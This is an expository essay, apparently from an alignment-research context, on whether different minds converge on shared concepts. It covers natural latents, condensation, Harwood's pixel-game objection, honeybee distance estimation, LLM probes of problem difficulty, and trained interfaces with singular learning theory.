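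Information that players pass on imperfectly can survive if they make fewer and fewer mistakes. If the chance of an error is 1/4 at the first step, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, the last player's answer is still right about 61 per cent of the time, even on an endless line. The theorem therefore describes the limit, in which the losses at each step shrink to nothing. It also applies to information about one chosen original, M₀, and a summary that works for one M₀ may not work for another.

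The theorem suggests a way to extend the gas argument from properties to objects. A drop of dye put anywhere in a bottle of water spreads, and eventually the left half holds half of it. But as long as the cap stays on, the amount of dye in the whole bottle doesn't change. An agent that records what is in the bottle can still use that record tomorrow, while a separate record for the left half soon becomes useless.

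Conservation alone doesn't single out the bottle, since the bottle and the moon together also keep all their dye. *The Plan* describes a partial remedy, looking for parts of a large summary that can each be read off from different pieces of the system. Any spoonful from the bottle shows how strong its dye is, but no sample of the moon does, so the summary of the pair splits into a part about the bottle and a part about the moon. Wentworth and Lorell use this method to recover the separate wires and transistors of a circuit.

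### Two thousand flips of one coin

Natural latents express the same idea without a line of messages. Wentworth and Lorell allow both conditions on a natural latent Λ over two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, to hold with a small error ε:

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| **Mediation** | I(X₁; X₂ \| Λ) ≤ ε | Once Λ is known, each part reveals almost nothing more about the other |
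| **Redundancy** | H(Λ \| X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ \| X₂) ≤ ε | Either part alone almost determines Λ |

H(Λ | X₁) is a *conditional entropy*, the average number of bits of uncertainty about Λ that remain for someone who knows X₁. When ε is zero, the conditions hold exactly. Temperature meets them approximately for two well-separated regions of a gas. A thermometer in either region gives the temperature of both, and someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about the motion in one region from the detailed motion in the other.

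A coin makes the conditions easier to check. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 2,000 times, and let X₁ be the first thousand flips and X₂ the second thousand. If p is the chance of heads, the share of heads in a block typically misses p by

√(p(1 − p) / 1,000)

which is at most 0.016. Each block therefore gives the bias to within about 1.6 percentage points, and the two estimates will usually be close. This is redundancy.

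If the first block has 620 heads, a sensible forecast for the second is 620, give or take about 22. If we then learn that the bias is exactly 62 per cent, the forecast narrows to 620, give or take about 15, and the first block becomes irrelevant. This is mediation, because once the bias is known, any pattern in the first block is luck that the second won't share.

The two conditions conflict over how precise Λ should be. If Λ is the bias to six decimal places, mediation is almost perfect, but neither block can determine that many digits. Rounding the bias to the nearest ten percentage points lets either block determine Λ nearly always, but it weakens mediation. Someone who knows only that the bias is between 55 and 65 per cent can still learn from 640 heads in the first block to expect more than 600 in the second. The best summary is about as precise as one block allows, so it depends on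 how long the blocks are.

Wentworth and Lorell calculate the effect of such errors for a very coarse summary that records only whether a block has more heads or more tails. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, seeing only one block leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. Most of this uncertainty comes from the roughly 6 per cent of possible biases close enough to one half that the blocks might disagree. The majority doesn't mediate between the blocks, but their theorem still applies to it and implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

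### What two agents must share

The theorem behind that number has a short proof in the exact case. Alice has a variable that either part of the world determines, so it equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Bob has a latent variable that makes X₁ and X₂ independent. Given Bob's latent, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) must also be independent. But they are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it has just one possible value. So Alice's variable is a function of Bob's latent. With small errors, the uncertainty that remains about Alice's variable given Bob's latent is at most the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy.

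A natural latent is therefore both the smallest variable that mediates between the two parts and the largest that each part determines. If Alice and Bob each have a natural latent over the same parts, each can work out the other's. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this second property gives minds a reason to use natural latents, because a mind that must cope with losing any single input benefits from tracking what it could recover from the others.

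Alice and Bob still have to agree on the two parts and their probabilities, and each needs a latent that satisfies mediation. They can disagree about anything else. Bob's latent can contain any amount of further detail, and his brain can work in any way.

Even under these assumptions, there may be no natural latent to share. An exact one exists only if some quantity takes the same value in both parts and the parts are otherwise independent. Suppose X₁ is the result of a coin flip and X₂ is a report of it that is wrong one time in ten. The two are related, but no quantity other than a constant is always the same in both. Alice might take the flip as her latent and Bob might take the report. They make identical predictions and each latent satisfies mediation, but neither agent can reliably work out the other's latent.

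When a natural latent exists, the theorem determines which information the agents share but not how they divide it into concepts. Alice might describe a gas by its temperature and volume, and Bob by the product and ratio of the two. Each can translate the other's description, just as people who speak of "glass" and "matched" can translate for people who speak of "glass" and "holds a drink". *The Plan* lists how agents represent information as an open problem, since natural latents reveal much about what information agents communicate but much less about how they represent it.

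### Condensation: concepts as well-filed notebooks

A related theory, which Sam Eisenstat published in 2025 as *condensation*, goes further because it sorts information into separate concepts. Demski (2025) explains it with an information desk in *Condensation*, a review of the theory. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The clerks keep the answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it is relevant to. To serve a visitor, a clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The *score* is the amount of text the clerk has to fetch, and lower is better.

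The best system stores material shared by several answers in separate notebooks and labels each notebook with exactly the questions that need it. Ordinary compression would put everything into one short book, but a clerk would then need the whole book to answer even the simplest question. A separate notebook for each question would repeat any shared material, so a clerk answering two questions would have to carry that material twice.

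*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) works through a small example. A fair coin decides whether three words will be about animals or tools. Each word is then chosen with equal probability from "cat" and "dog" if the topic is animals, or from "hammer" and "saw" if it is tools. That makes four bits, one for the topic and one for each word. The table gives the number of bits a clerk must read under three filing systems.

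| Question | Least possible | Each word filed whole | Topic filed under all three words | Topic filed under words 2 and 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one word | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the system that files the topic under all three words reaches the minimum every time. Eisenstat calls this *perfect condensation*. He proved that any two systems that achieve it for the same questions must largely agree. For any group of questions, the notebooks tagged for every question in the group, taken together, contain the same information in both systems. If the systems are only nearly perfect, the agreement is approximate.

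A natural latent is the special case in which a single notebook holds everything the answers share. Suppose Λ is a natural latent over X₁, X₂ and so on. Put Λ in a notebook with every tag, and put what remains of each Xᵢ in a notebook of its own, which a clerk can read only alongside Λ. A visitor who asks about a group of variables A then costs

H(Λ) + Σ H(Xᵢ | Λ), summed over the variables in A

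The variables are independent given Λ (mediation), so this total is the joint entropy of Λ and the whole group. The group already determines Λ (redundancy), so the total equals the entropy of the group, which is the least possible. The topic in Kirchner's example works this way, because any one word reveals it and the words are otherwise unrelated. Condensation also covers cases that a single natural latent can't describe, such as a fact that bears on words 2 and 3 but not on word 1.

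Perfect condensation isn't always possible, even approximately. Suppose glass bottles, plastic bottles, marbles and bricks are equally common, and call an object "matched" if it is both glass and able to hold a drink, or neither. Any two of the features "glass", "holds a drink" and "matched" are unrelated, but together they determine the third. A clerk who keeps notebooks for "glass" and "holds a drink" has to fetch both when a visitor asks whether something is matched, reading two bits to give a one-bit answer. A clerk who keeps notebooks for "glass" and "matched" has the same problem with "holds a drink". Which system requires less reading depends on which questions visitors ask most often, so here the choice of concepts does depend on the agent.

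In other cases, two good systems correspond only loosely. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, gives the example of a random walk, in which a walker takes a thousand steps, each randomly left or right. Alice might summarise the walk by the walker's position at step 500, then at steps 250 and 750, and so on in finer detail. Bob might begin with step 400 and continue with steps 200 and 700. Both systems capture the structure of the walk, but Alice's most important concept isn't among Bob's, and he can estimate it only by combining a few of his own. More generally, a few concepts in either system nearly determine each concept in the other. Eisenstat proves few-to-one matches of this kind for systems close enough to perfect condensation, and one-to-one matches if the concepts also bear on sufficiently different sets of questions. He leaves open whether a few-to-one match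 is the best possible result for the random walk.

According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's approach too objective because it suggests that there is one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat would rather explain what agents have in common without assuming this. Demski notes that the mathematics doesn't reflect this difference, since it too gives conditions under which there is one correct set of concepts. The mathematics also leaves out how much computation a clerk needs to work out an answer from the notebooks, although for real minds that amount may affect which concepts are worth having.

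### Soto's objection and the reply from chaos

Soto doubted that even pressure is a good summary for every observer. Each value of the pressure corresponds to a group of possible arrangements of the molecules. Someone who cares where one molecule is would group the arrangements differently, and could learn nothing about its position from the pressure. Soto concluded that pressure seems natural to people because they care about large-scale patterns.

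Wentworth replied that pressure, temperature and volume are still the right summary for this person. If they measure the gas now and want to predict where the molecule will be later, chaos means they can't improve on the forecast from those three quantities unless they measure the molecules with extraordinary precision. If they care only about a detail as fine as the tenth binary digit of the molecule's position, no summary will help them do better than guessing. An observer can therefore ignore some of the information in the three quantities, but keeping more than they contain won't improve the prediction without that precision.

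This is a good answer about the gas, but it doesn't cover differences in what observers can measure, which Wentworth accepts can lead to different summaries. Suppose the argon is a mixture of two isotopes with slightly different masses. An observer who can't distinguish them needs the total number of atoms N, while one who can needs both N₁ and N₂. All three numbers are conserved, so the physics supports either summary, and which one an observer uses depends on its instruments. But N = N₁ + N₂, so the second observer can always work out what the first one knows, which makes the first summary a coarser version of the second that doesn't conflict with it.

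Some differences between observers' senses are harder to reconcile. Suppose the box also contains traces of a radioactive gas, which only an observer with a Geiger counter can detect, and a smelly gas, which only an observer with a nose can detect. If each observer has just one of these, they will track different gases, and neither can work out the other's summary. Wentworth expects instruments to close such gaps. Soto found this reasonable but wanted quantitative arguments for it, and so far there are none for agents in general.

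A commenter on their exchange tried to define a natural summary, without mentioning observers, as one that many other things depend on. Pressure affects a great many other things, while very little depends on Daniel Dennett's example of the "centre" of the American population, a point with half the population on either side. Soto answered that anyone can construct just as many groupings that depend on the centre as groupings that depend on pressure. The ugly duckling theorem raises the same difficulty, because if all groupings count equally, none has an advantage. Anyone defending the definition needs a reason to give some groupings more weight. Limited precision is part of that reason, since no instrument could detect most of the groupings that a logician can construct.

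### The coarse-graining objection

In February 2026 another critic argued, with entropy as the main example, that observers' choices enter the physics of a gas before anyone looks for a summary. Ludwig Boltzmann defined entropy as S = k log W, where W is the number of microscopic arrangements that fit the large-scale state of the gas. But positions and velocities vary continuously, so there are infinitely many arrangements. To get a finite number, physicists divide the possibilities into small cells and count the cells, a step called *coarse-graining*. Classical mechanics does not fix the size of the cells.

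The size of the cells matters less than this suggests, because it doesn't affect the differences in entropy between large-scale states with the same number of atoms. Making the cells smaller increases W by the same factor for each of these states, so their entropies all rise by the same amount. The quantities in Wentworth's argument, such as the total energy of the gas, don't depend on the cells at all.

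The critic used a theorem of Joseph Liouville to raise a deeper problem. The theorem implies that the entropy of the exact probability distribution over arrangements never changes, so entropy grows only in a coarse-grained description. In classical mechanics, the exact state of the gas now determines its exact state an hour ago. Collisions therefore spread information into details that an observer with limited precision can't read, rather than destroying it.

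The gas argument therefore needs a premise about minds, namely that every observer makes some error. This is surely true of any physical observer, but an imaginary mind with perfect precision and unlimited computing power could predict every atom and would not need temperature. The summary therefore results from both the chaos in the gas and a limit that all observers share. So the argument for an environment-structure account also supports the convergent reading of the mind-structure account, because it explains the common summary partly by something all minds have in common.

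The critic also objected that temperature has no single microscopic basis. In argon it reflects the average kinetic energy of the atoms, but radiation, which consists of massless photons, also has a temperature. This doesn't seem to count against the argument, because the conditions for a natural latent concern how a system's parts are related, not what they are made of. Temperature can therefore meet those conditions in argon and in radiation for different reasons. A more serious limit is that the simplest derivations of a gas's behaviour assume that its particles hardly interact, while most of the things people name are solids and liquids, whose particles interact strongly. For those, somebody has to show separately which information lasts.

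The critic's argument about data also applies outside physics. Every measurement is a physical interaction at some scale, and people design instruments to record what their theories treat as important. A collection of photographs, medical scans and satellite images covers more of the world than photographs alone, but people chose what to record in all of them. This weakens the evidence from similarities among large neural networks, which mostly learn from such records. The objection doesn't apply to Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, which starts from observables that both agents already share.

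### What the agent supplies

Someone has to choose the observables before the theorems can apply. Eisenstat calls them "given" variables for this reason. Demski explains that he avoided the word "observable" because dividing observations into variables already imposes concepts on them. The given variables may be ideas the agent already has, and Demski finds it best to think of them as the questions that interest the agent. A theorem that starts from these questions can show which further concepts the agent should form, but not why it had those questions.

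Kirchner found that this choice can determine whether there are any shared concepts to detect. He extracted features from GPT-2 small, an early language model, and used a version of the condensation score to test whether they captured information that several words in a passage share, treating each position in the passage as one variable. For the openings of children's stories, the features improved the score, and the best of them responded to "once upon a time there was a". For random passages from the web, no method improved it by more than about a tenth of a bit. Kirchner doesn't conclude that ordinary text lacks shared concepts. He suggests that grammatical units such as phrases might work better as variables, since the fifth word of one random passage has nothing in particular to do with the fifth word of another. He has not yet tested whether two good representations agree with each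 other, as Eisenstat's theorem predicts.

The size of the parts matters too. If each of the 2,000 coin flips is a separate part, the bias no longer meets the redundancy condition. Before any flips, when every bias is equally likely, a guess of 50 per cent is typically wrong by about 29 percentage points. A single flip reduces that error only to about 24. The coin and the flips haven't changed, but a mind that could compare only single flips would find no natural latent.

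Agents also differ in how long they need information to last. In the first milliseconds after someone claps inside a large box of gas, the pressure varies from place to place, and a creature with ears can use that. A minute later, only the energy, the number of atoms and the volume matter. Over a week, heat leaks through any real wall, and the temperature of the room becomes a better predictor of the gas's state than the gas's original energy. Wentworth and Lorell allow for this in one of their examples, a system in which part of the state almost certainly stays the same for some period T while the rest becomes thoroughly mixed. The dynamics determine what lasts for each value of T, but a creature's speed and lifespan affect which values matter to it.

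Whether a summary is a natural latent can depend on which parts we choose. Suppose a factory makes bottles in a single mould, which stamps the maker's mark on the right side of each. Let X₁ and X₂ be two of these bottles. The shape of the mould is a natural latent, because we can work it out from either bottle and, once we know it, a flaw in one bottle gives us no information about the other. The shape of the left half alone is not a natural latent, because it leaves out the mark, which the bottles also share. But if X₁ and X₂ are only the left halves of the two bottles, the shape of the left half meets both conditions, and the theorem guarantees its translation just as it did for the whole shape.

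A defender could reply that the world determines what the parts are, because there is empty space between two bottles and none between the halves of one. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the parts as separate in space or time, but their mathematics doesn't require this. A rule that parts must have gaps between them would therefore need its own justification. It would also have to allow for things that people treat as distinct although no gap separates them, such as a hand and an arm.

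## A 36-pixel game: one world, different goals and limits

In the gas, collisions wipe out nearly everything an observer might have tracked, so observers with very different interests end up tracking the same few quantities. In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood describes a much simpler world in which no such process removes the alternatives. This lets him change an agent's limits or goals, hold everything else fixed, and ask which concepts the agent would form.

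The world is a board of 36 pixels, in six rows and six columns, and each pixel is black or white. An agent sees the whole board and controls a cursor, which starts in the top left corner. At each step, it can move the cursor one square or flip the colour of the pixel under it. After a million steps, the agent scores one point for every black pixel in the top half and one for every white pixel in the bottom half. The board then resets to a random pattern. A million steps is more than enough for a perfect score of 36, because the agent can visit every pixel in 35 moves and needs at most 36 flips.

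### Two programs with the same score

Harwood compares two programs that always score 36. Both visit the pixels in order, but they decide differently whether to flip. The first is a lookup table with separate rules for each pixel. If the cursor is at row 1, column 1 and the pixel is white, the program flips it and moves on, and if the pixel is black, it just moves on. Two rules for each of 36 pixels make 72 rules. The second program needs only four:

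| Cursor position | Pixel is white | Pixel is black |
|---|---|---|
| **Top half** | flip, then move on | move on |
| **Bottom half** | move on | flip, then move on |

The second program also has to define "top half", but this takes only one short line if the program can read the row number. "Top half" is a concept in the usual sense, since it treats 18 pixels as one kind of thing. Harwood expects training that penalises long programs to produce something like the second program, while training without the penalty might produce the first. The two agents would then have the same world, senses and goal, but only one would divide the board into halves.

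The lookup table relies on concepts more than it appears to. The board has 2³⁶ possible patterns, about 69 billion, and the cursor can be in 36 places, so a table with an entry for every situation would need about 2.5 trillion entries. Harwood's table needs only 72 because each rule leaves out the other 35 pixels. Leaving them out is safe because flipping one pixel never affects another and the score adds up pixel by pixel. Even the long program therefore relies on a summary, which depends largely on how the board works.

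### Changing only the goal

Harwood next imagines two agents that must both keep their programs short. Agent A plays by the original rule. Agent B scores a point for every white pixel on the outer rim and every black pixel in the inner four-by-four square. B can use the same four rules as A, with "middle square" in place of "top half" and "outer rim" in place of "bottom half".

Neither agent could work out the other's groups from its own. The top and bottom halves each contain 8 middle pixels and 10 rim pixels, so knowing which half a pixel is in doesn't help predict whether it is in the middle. A board that gives A a perfect score of 36 would give B only 18, the average for a random board.

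Both agents still distinguish single pixels and colours, and both rely on what a flip does. They group the pixels differently because their goals differ. For any way of dividing the board in two, some scoring rule makes that division the useful one. The row and column numbers make some divisions easier to describe than others, but they give no reason to prefer halves to a rim and a middle.

### Four conditions and the charge of triviality

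Harwood concludes that we should expect two minds to share concepts only if they have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. Constraints include memory, speed and whatever training rewards. His example is a tarantula, which would not form a concept of Bulgaria no matter how many lectures on Bulgarian history it was exposed to.

A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis could add all four conditions to it. Harwood objects that the "wide variety" of minds it covers would then no longer be very wide. The hypothesis would come close to what he calls the "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", that minds will share concepts if they are identical. He adds, half in jest, that for any concept a defender names, he could design a mind that lacks it by changing one of the four conditions.

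The seriousness of this charge depends on how similar the minds have to be. Alex Altair, who discussed the question with Harwood, suggested that small changes in a goal might change an agent's concepts only slightly, while a large change in concepts would require an exponentially different goal. On the board, small changes in the goal do have small effects. If A's scoring rule changes for one pixel, that pixel moves to the other group. But 18 such changes turn A's rule into B's, and each rule along the way has its own best division of the board. The large change in concepts from A to B therefore doesn't require an exponentially different goal, although the rules in between usually take longer to describe ("the top half, except for these seven pixels").

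Harwood also suggests a weaker hypothesis, that the world has an objectively good set of summaries, whether or not most minds use them. Showing that minds converge on these summaries would require a further proof, for example that no agent can achieve its goals well unless it can state them in those terms.

### Wentworth's reply: general ability

Wentworth replied that he accepts only one of the four conditions outright, that the minds must deal with mostly the same environment. He replaces the other three with the condition that the minds have acquired fairly general abilities. In his view, each environment has a specific, discrete set of natural abstractions, and a fully general agent must be able to use nearly all of them, even if it learns some only when it needs them. A narrower agent uses only some of them, so two narrow agents can have different concepts without either having an unnatural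 one.

The word "discrete" means that the hypothesis rules something out even for weak agents. A person could mark a bottle at any height and treat everything below the mark as an object, so the possible objects form a continuous range. Wentworth's view allows for agents with no concept of a bottle, but it predicts that we won't find one agent that picks out the bottom 63 per cent, another that picks out the bottom 64 per cent, and so on.

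Harwood asked whether Wentworth thought it was impossible to model the world in any other way. Wentworth said it was possible but far less efficient. An agent could simulate everything at the lowest level, which might take exponentially more computation, or it might need exponentially more training data. It could also use a summary that doesn't fit the world, but then its predictions would be wrong. He expects reasoning that is both efficient and correct to use natural abstractions.

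The only saving this large on the board comes from replacing the full table of 2.5 trillion entries with Harwood's lookup table of 72 rules. Each extra pixel more than doubles the full table but adds only two rules to Harwood's. A and B can both make this saving in the same way, as Wentworth would predict. Grouping the pixels saves much less, reducing the 72 rules to four, and the two agents group them differently.

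If A and B were more general, they would agree with each other, but only because both would stop using groups larger than a pixel. Suppose an agent must be ready for any of the 69 billion possible target patterns and learns which one applies only when the game starts. It can store the 36 target colours and flip every pixel that doesn't match. This program is very short and doesn't use halves, rims or middles.

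Harwood's example doesn't refute Wentworth, because Wentworth's theory gives no reason to expect natural groups of pixels here. If each pixel's starting colour is random, the pixels share no information for a summary to capture. For the same reason, the board can't provide evidence that natural groups exist in richer worlds. Other commenters suggested that any mind would need the concept of counting numbers, but A and B can both play perfectly without counting.

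A small addition to the game would make the general-ability reply apply. Suppose a switch flips all 18 pixels in the top half at once, and each game lasts only a few dozen steps. B would save time by using the switch whenever more than half of those pixels were the wrong colour. It would then have a use for the concept "top half", although halves play no part in its scoring rule. Another commenter explained the hypothesis similarly, saying that the world has a few levers that control much of what happens later, so agents with very different long-term goals all have reason to understand them.

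In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each a sequence of steps, with a chance of success that is never too far below the best possible. They prove that the agent's choices contain enough information to estimate how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

To see how the proof works, suppose that flips sometimes fail. We offer the agent a choice of two goals. It can start by moving right and then have at most k of its next 100 flips succeed, or it can start by moving down and have more than k succeed. Its first move shows which outcome it treats as more likely. If we raise k and a near-optimal agent switches from down to right at about 70, flips must succeed about 70 per cent of the time. The longer the sequences an agent can handle, the more accurate the reconstruction. The paper also proves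 that no such reconstruction is possible for agents that pursue only the immediate results of their next action. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main result to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything, and shows that competence at a smaller range of goals is enough.

These theorems support Wentworth's claim that general ability requires knowledge of the world, but they don't show that general agents will group things in the same way. A complete model of Harwood's board describes what each move and flip does, and an agent could have that model without any concept of a half or a rim.

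### Putting both players on one board

Another reader of Harwood's post suggested letting A and B play on the same board. They would want the same colour for 18 of the pixels and opposite colours for the other 18 (the 10 rim pixels in the top half and the 8 middle pixels in the bottom half). If A can't tell the two groups apart, it will waste time checking pixels that B has no reason to change. A therefore benefits from learning "outer rim" and "middle square", which help it predict B's moves. This is a good counterexample, even within Harwood's toy world, to his claim that agents need similar goals to share concepts.

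The example doesn't show that A must learn B's groups. A could keep going round the board and correcting whatever is wrong, and a heavy enough penalty on long programs would favour that strategy. The reader allowed for this by assuming that A has enough capacity to learn. A's environment explains why A learns the concept, but that environment now includes B's goal, which is the original reason the rim matters.

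Harwood's honeybee example raises the same issue outside the game. Bees dance to tell each other where to find nectar, and he takes a certain dance to stand for flowers about 40 metres away. People don't ordinarily have this concept because they have no use for it. A defender might reply that people can easily learn it from a description. Harwood answers that they learn it only if they want to understand bees, and that even then researchers took years to work out the dances.

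Bees measure distance differently from people. A returning honeybee waggles her body for longer to indicate a more distant food source. Early researchers thought that she judged distance by how much energy she had used, but *Honeybee Odometry* describes growing evidence that, over a few hundred metres, she relies on how far the image of the world moves across her eyes. Nearby objects produce more of this motion than distant ones, so a short flight between bushes can seem as far to her as a long one over open ground. *Path integration and optic flow in flying insects* reviews experiments in which bees flew through tunnels with patterned walls that produced strong image motion. Their dances indicated much greater distances than they had flown.

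Memory also affects how bees estimate distance. Menzel and Galizia (2024), in *Landmark knowledge overrides optic flow in honeybee waggle dance distance estimation*, trained bees to fly 321 metres and then through a six-metre tunnel to reach food. When the bees could see familiar landmarks from inside the tunnel, they averaged 4.3 waggles per run of the dance. When screens hid the landmarks, the bees averaged 8.1 over the same distance.

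How a bee groups journeys therefore depends partly on how her eyes and memory work. People have learned much about this grouping, as the reply from shared boards predicts. But they learned it to understand bees, and they still measure their own journeys in kilometres.

### Concepts about the thinker's own workings

A can learn about the rim by watching B play, but the boundaries of Yudkowsky's reflective concepts depend on what happens inside a thinker. In his comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he suggested that an AI that shares our concept of an electron but lacks "easy to understand" might instead sort problems by which of "seven different categories of methods" work on them. He added that this concept of ease might be general enough for an AI to have some equivalent.

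Yudkowsky thinks people usually don't notice when a concept is reflective, because they project its boundary onto the world. Another commenter gave "appealing" as a further example of a reflective concept, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as examples of non-reflective ones.

The commenter on *The Plan* who offered "love" and "humor" as counterexamples to Wentworth agreed that natural abstractions exist, but thought "consciousness" was probably another exception. If people call things funny because of how human minds react to them, a mind without that reaction would have no reason of its own to group those things together.

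It might still have a reason to do so if it had to deal with people. One reader pointed out that we could define "easy to understand" in terms of facts about a particular thinker. We could then learn to predict what intelligent aliens find easy, even if we found different things easy. Wentworth later agreed that an AI wouldn't use the concept internally as people do, but thought "easy for a human to understand" might be a natural concept for any mind that has to predict humans. This is much like A learning about the rim to predict B. Wentworth's point explains how an AI could acquire the human concept, but not whether it would apply a similar concept to itself.

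Language models provide a partial test using a related concept, the difficulty of a problem. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, studied 60 models with linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. For mathematics competition problems, the best probe's difficulty ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with a ranking based on students' performance.

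*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) compared how difficult problems were for humans with how often a model solved them. Before the model began its answer, probes could predict human difficulty with a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 and the model's success rate with a correlation of 0.40 to 0.64. The correlation between human difficulty and the probe's estimate of the model's own difficulty also fell as a model reasoned for longer, from about 0.65 to about 0.45 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

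These models seem to contain separate information about what is hard for people and what is hard for the models themselves. This supports Yudkowsky's view that the boundaries of reflective concepts vary between minds, but it counts against his suggestion that an AI might have no equivalent. The evidence is limited, because a probe can detect information that a model doesn't use as a concept. A formula based only on the words in each problem already predicted human difficulty with a correlation of 0.72 to 0.74. Lugoloobi and Russell did find that shifting a small model's activity in the "easier" direction improved its accuracy, so that direction affects the model's behavior. But all these models learned from text in which people often discuss what they find hard, so we can't tell from them whether a mind that had never encountered people would form a concept of difficulty.

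## Two trained components and the signal between them

On Harwood's board, two agents with different goals had no reason to form the same concepts. The convergent reading of the mind-structure account could start from the more modest claim that learners with the same task end up with equivalent concepts, even if they begin from different random settings or learn by different methods. *Toward Statistical Mechanics Of Interfaces Under Selection Pressure* describes how this might happen in about the simplest system with internal communication.

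Imagine two electronic components in a row, a sender and a receiver. Training adjusts both until the pair passes on a yes-or-no signal correctly. A low voltage means "no" and a high voltage means "yes", both at the sender's input and at the receiver's output. Nobody specifies what the voltages on the wire between them should mean, so training determines it.

An *interface* is the set of signals that one part of a system may pass to another, together with what each signal means. This system has one interface at the input, one on the wire and one at the output. At the input, anything up to 1.2 volts might mean "no" and anything from 3.5 volts up might mean "yes", while voltages in between would have no guaranteed meaning. The wire could use a stranger code, in which voltages below 0.5 or above 4.6 both mean "no" and voltages from 2.6 to 3.8 mean "yes". This code would work as long as both components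 used it.

If Iₖ(b) is the set of voltages that stand for the answer b at interface k, and fₖ is what component k does to a voltage, the components keep to the interfaces when, for both answers,

fₖ(x) ∈ Iₖ₊₁(b) for every x in Iₖ(b)

The sender's condition mentions only the input and the wire, and the receiver's mentions only the wire and the output. Once we have chosen the three interfaces, any acceptable sender therefore works with any acceptable receiver. The number of acceptable pairs is the number of senders multiplied by the number of receivers, and its logarithm is a sum:

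H = H₁ + H₂

The central guess is that training will probably end with interfaces for which H is close to its maximum, because far more settings of the components implement those interfaces than any others. This resembles the argument about the gas, in which nearly all possible arrangements of the atoms look the same on a large scale. If the guess is right, many different training processes for the same task should produce the same interfaces.

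### Counting the pairs

The count is easy to do by hand if there are only four voltages (0, 1, 2 and 3) and each component can be any function from these voltages to themselves. Let 0 mean "no" and 3 mean "yes" at both the input and the output. If the wire uses the same code, the sender must turn 0 into 0 and 3 into 3, but it can do anything with 1 and 2, which never arrive. That leaves 4 × 4 = 16 possible senders and, for the same reason, 16 possible receivers. The table compares this code with two looser ones.

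| Code on the wire | Senders | Receivers | Pairs | H in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for "no", 3 for "yes" | 16 | 16 | 256 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| 0 or 1 for "no", 3 for "yes" | 32 | 4 | 128 | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| 0 or 1 for "no", 2 or 3 for "yes" | 64 | 1 | 64 | 6 + 0 = 6 |

The strictest code works best in this system. A looser code gives the sender more freedom, but the receiver loses more than the sender gains because it has to respond correctly to every voltage the code allows.

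The three sets of pairs overlap. A sender that sends only 0 and 3 satisfies all three codes if its receiver treats 0 and 1 as "no" and 2 and 3 as "yes". We therefore can't add the counts together, or say which code a trained pair uses, without a further rule. The simplest rule is to go by the voltages the sender sends. The sender can use any of the four voltages for "no" and any of the other three for "yes", which makes twelve codes. Each allows 256 pairs, including the code that sends 3 for "no" and 0 for "yes".

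Twelve codes therefore tie for the largest H, and two training runs could easily settle on different ones. In all twelve, the wire carries one distinction, between "no" and "yes". If learners converge here, they converge on this distinction and not on the voltages that express it. A commenter on the sketch made a similar point about larger networks. Shuffling the 500 hidden units of a simple network, along with their connections, leaves its behaviour unchanged, and there are 500! ways to do it, a number with 1,135 digits. Another commenter replied that the units can be shuffled this way whatever the network has learned, so this fact can't be used to infer what it has learned.

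Noise on the wire would rule out most of the twelve tied codes. Suppose interference can shift any voltage by one step, though never below 0 or above 3. The receiver can then tell "no" from "yes" only if the sender uses 0 for one and 3 for the other, which leaves two codes. The physics of the wire, rather than the number of available settings, excludes the other ten. Because of such noise, engineers build signal buffers, which accept a wide range of voltages and output a narrower one so that small errors don't build up along a circuit.

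In *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations*, Wentworth describes the important quantity as near-minimal, although the original sketch has H near its maximum. The two descriptions agree if he meant a quantity with the opposite sign, such as the information needed to pick out the acceptable pairs from all 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible ones. The strictest code in the table has the largest H and needs the fewest bits. It allows one in 256 of the possible pairs, which takes 8 bits to specify, while the loosest code allows one in 1,024, which takes 10.

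He also limits the prediction to training processes that share a *loss*, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, so it doesn't apply to Harwood's two players.

### Why a learner might prefer roomy solutions

The guess that training favours interfaces with many settings draws on *singular learning theory*, a theory of networks in which many settings of the weights (the adjustable numbers) do equally well. Its founder, Sumio Watanabe, is not the Satosi Watanabe of the ugly duckling theorem.

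For example, two solutions might each have two weights, a and b, that can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The first works only if both weights are right, and its loss is a² + b². The second doesn't use b, so its loss is a². If we accept any loss below 0.0001, the acceptable settings of the first solution form a disc that covers about 0.008 per cent of the possible settings. Those of the second form a strip that covers 1 per cent. A learner that picked settings at random until one was good enough would land in the strip about 127 times as often as in the disc.

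As we demand a smaller loss ε, the acceptable region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the *learning coefficient*. It is 1 for the disc and 1/2 for the strip. After n examples, a Bayesian learner favours the solution with the lowest *free energy*, which is approximately

nL + λ log n

where L is the average loss per example. Suppose a crude solution has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 10, and a refined one has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 100. With a thousand examples, the refined solution saves 10 units of loss but costs about 620 in the other term, so the learner prefers the crude one. With a million examples it saves 10,000 and costs about 1,240, and the preference reverses.

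An entry that the sender or receiver never uses can take any value without affecting the loss, like the weight b. In *The Plan*, Wentworth says that singular learning theory, or something like it, gives the right mental picture of what it means for a network to have learned something. He adds that it doesn't explain how structure in the environment ends up represented in the network. He offers the interface sketch only as a rough idea of what such an explanation would look like.

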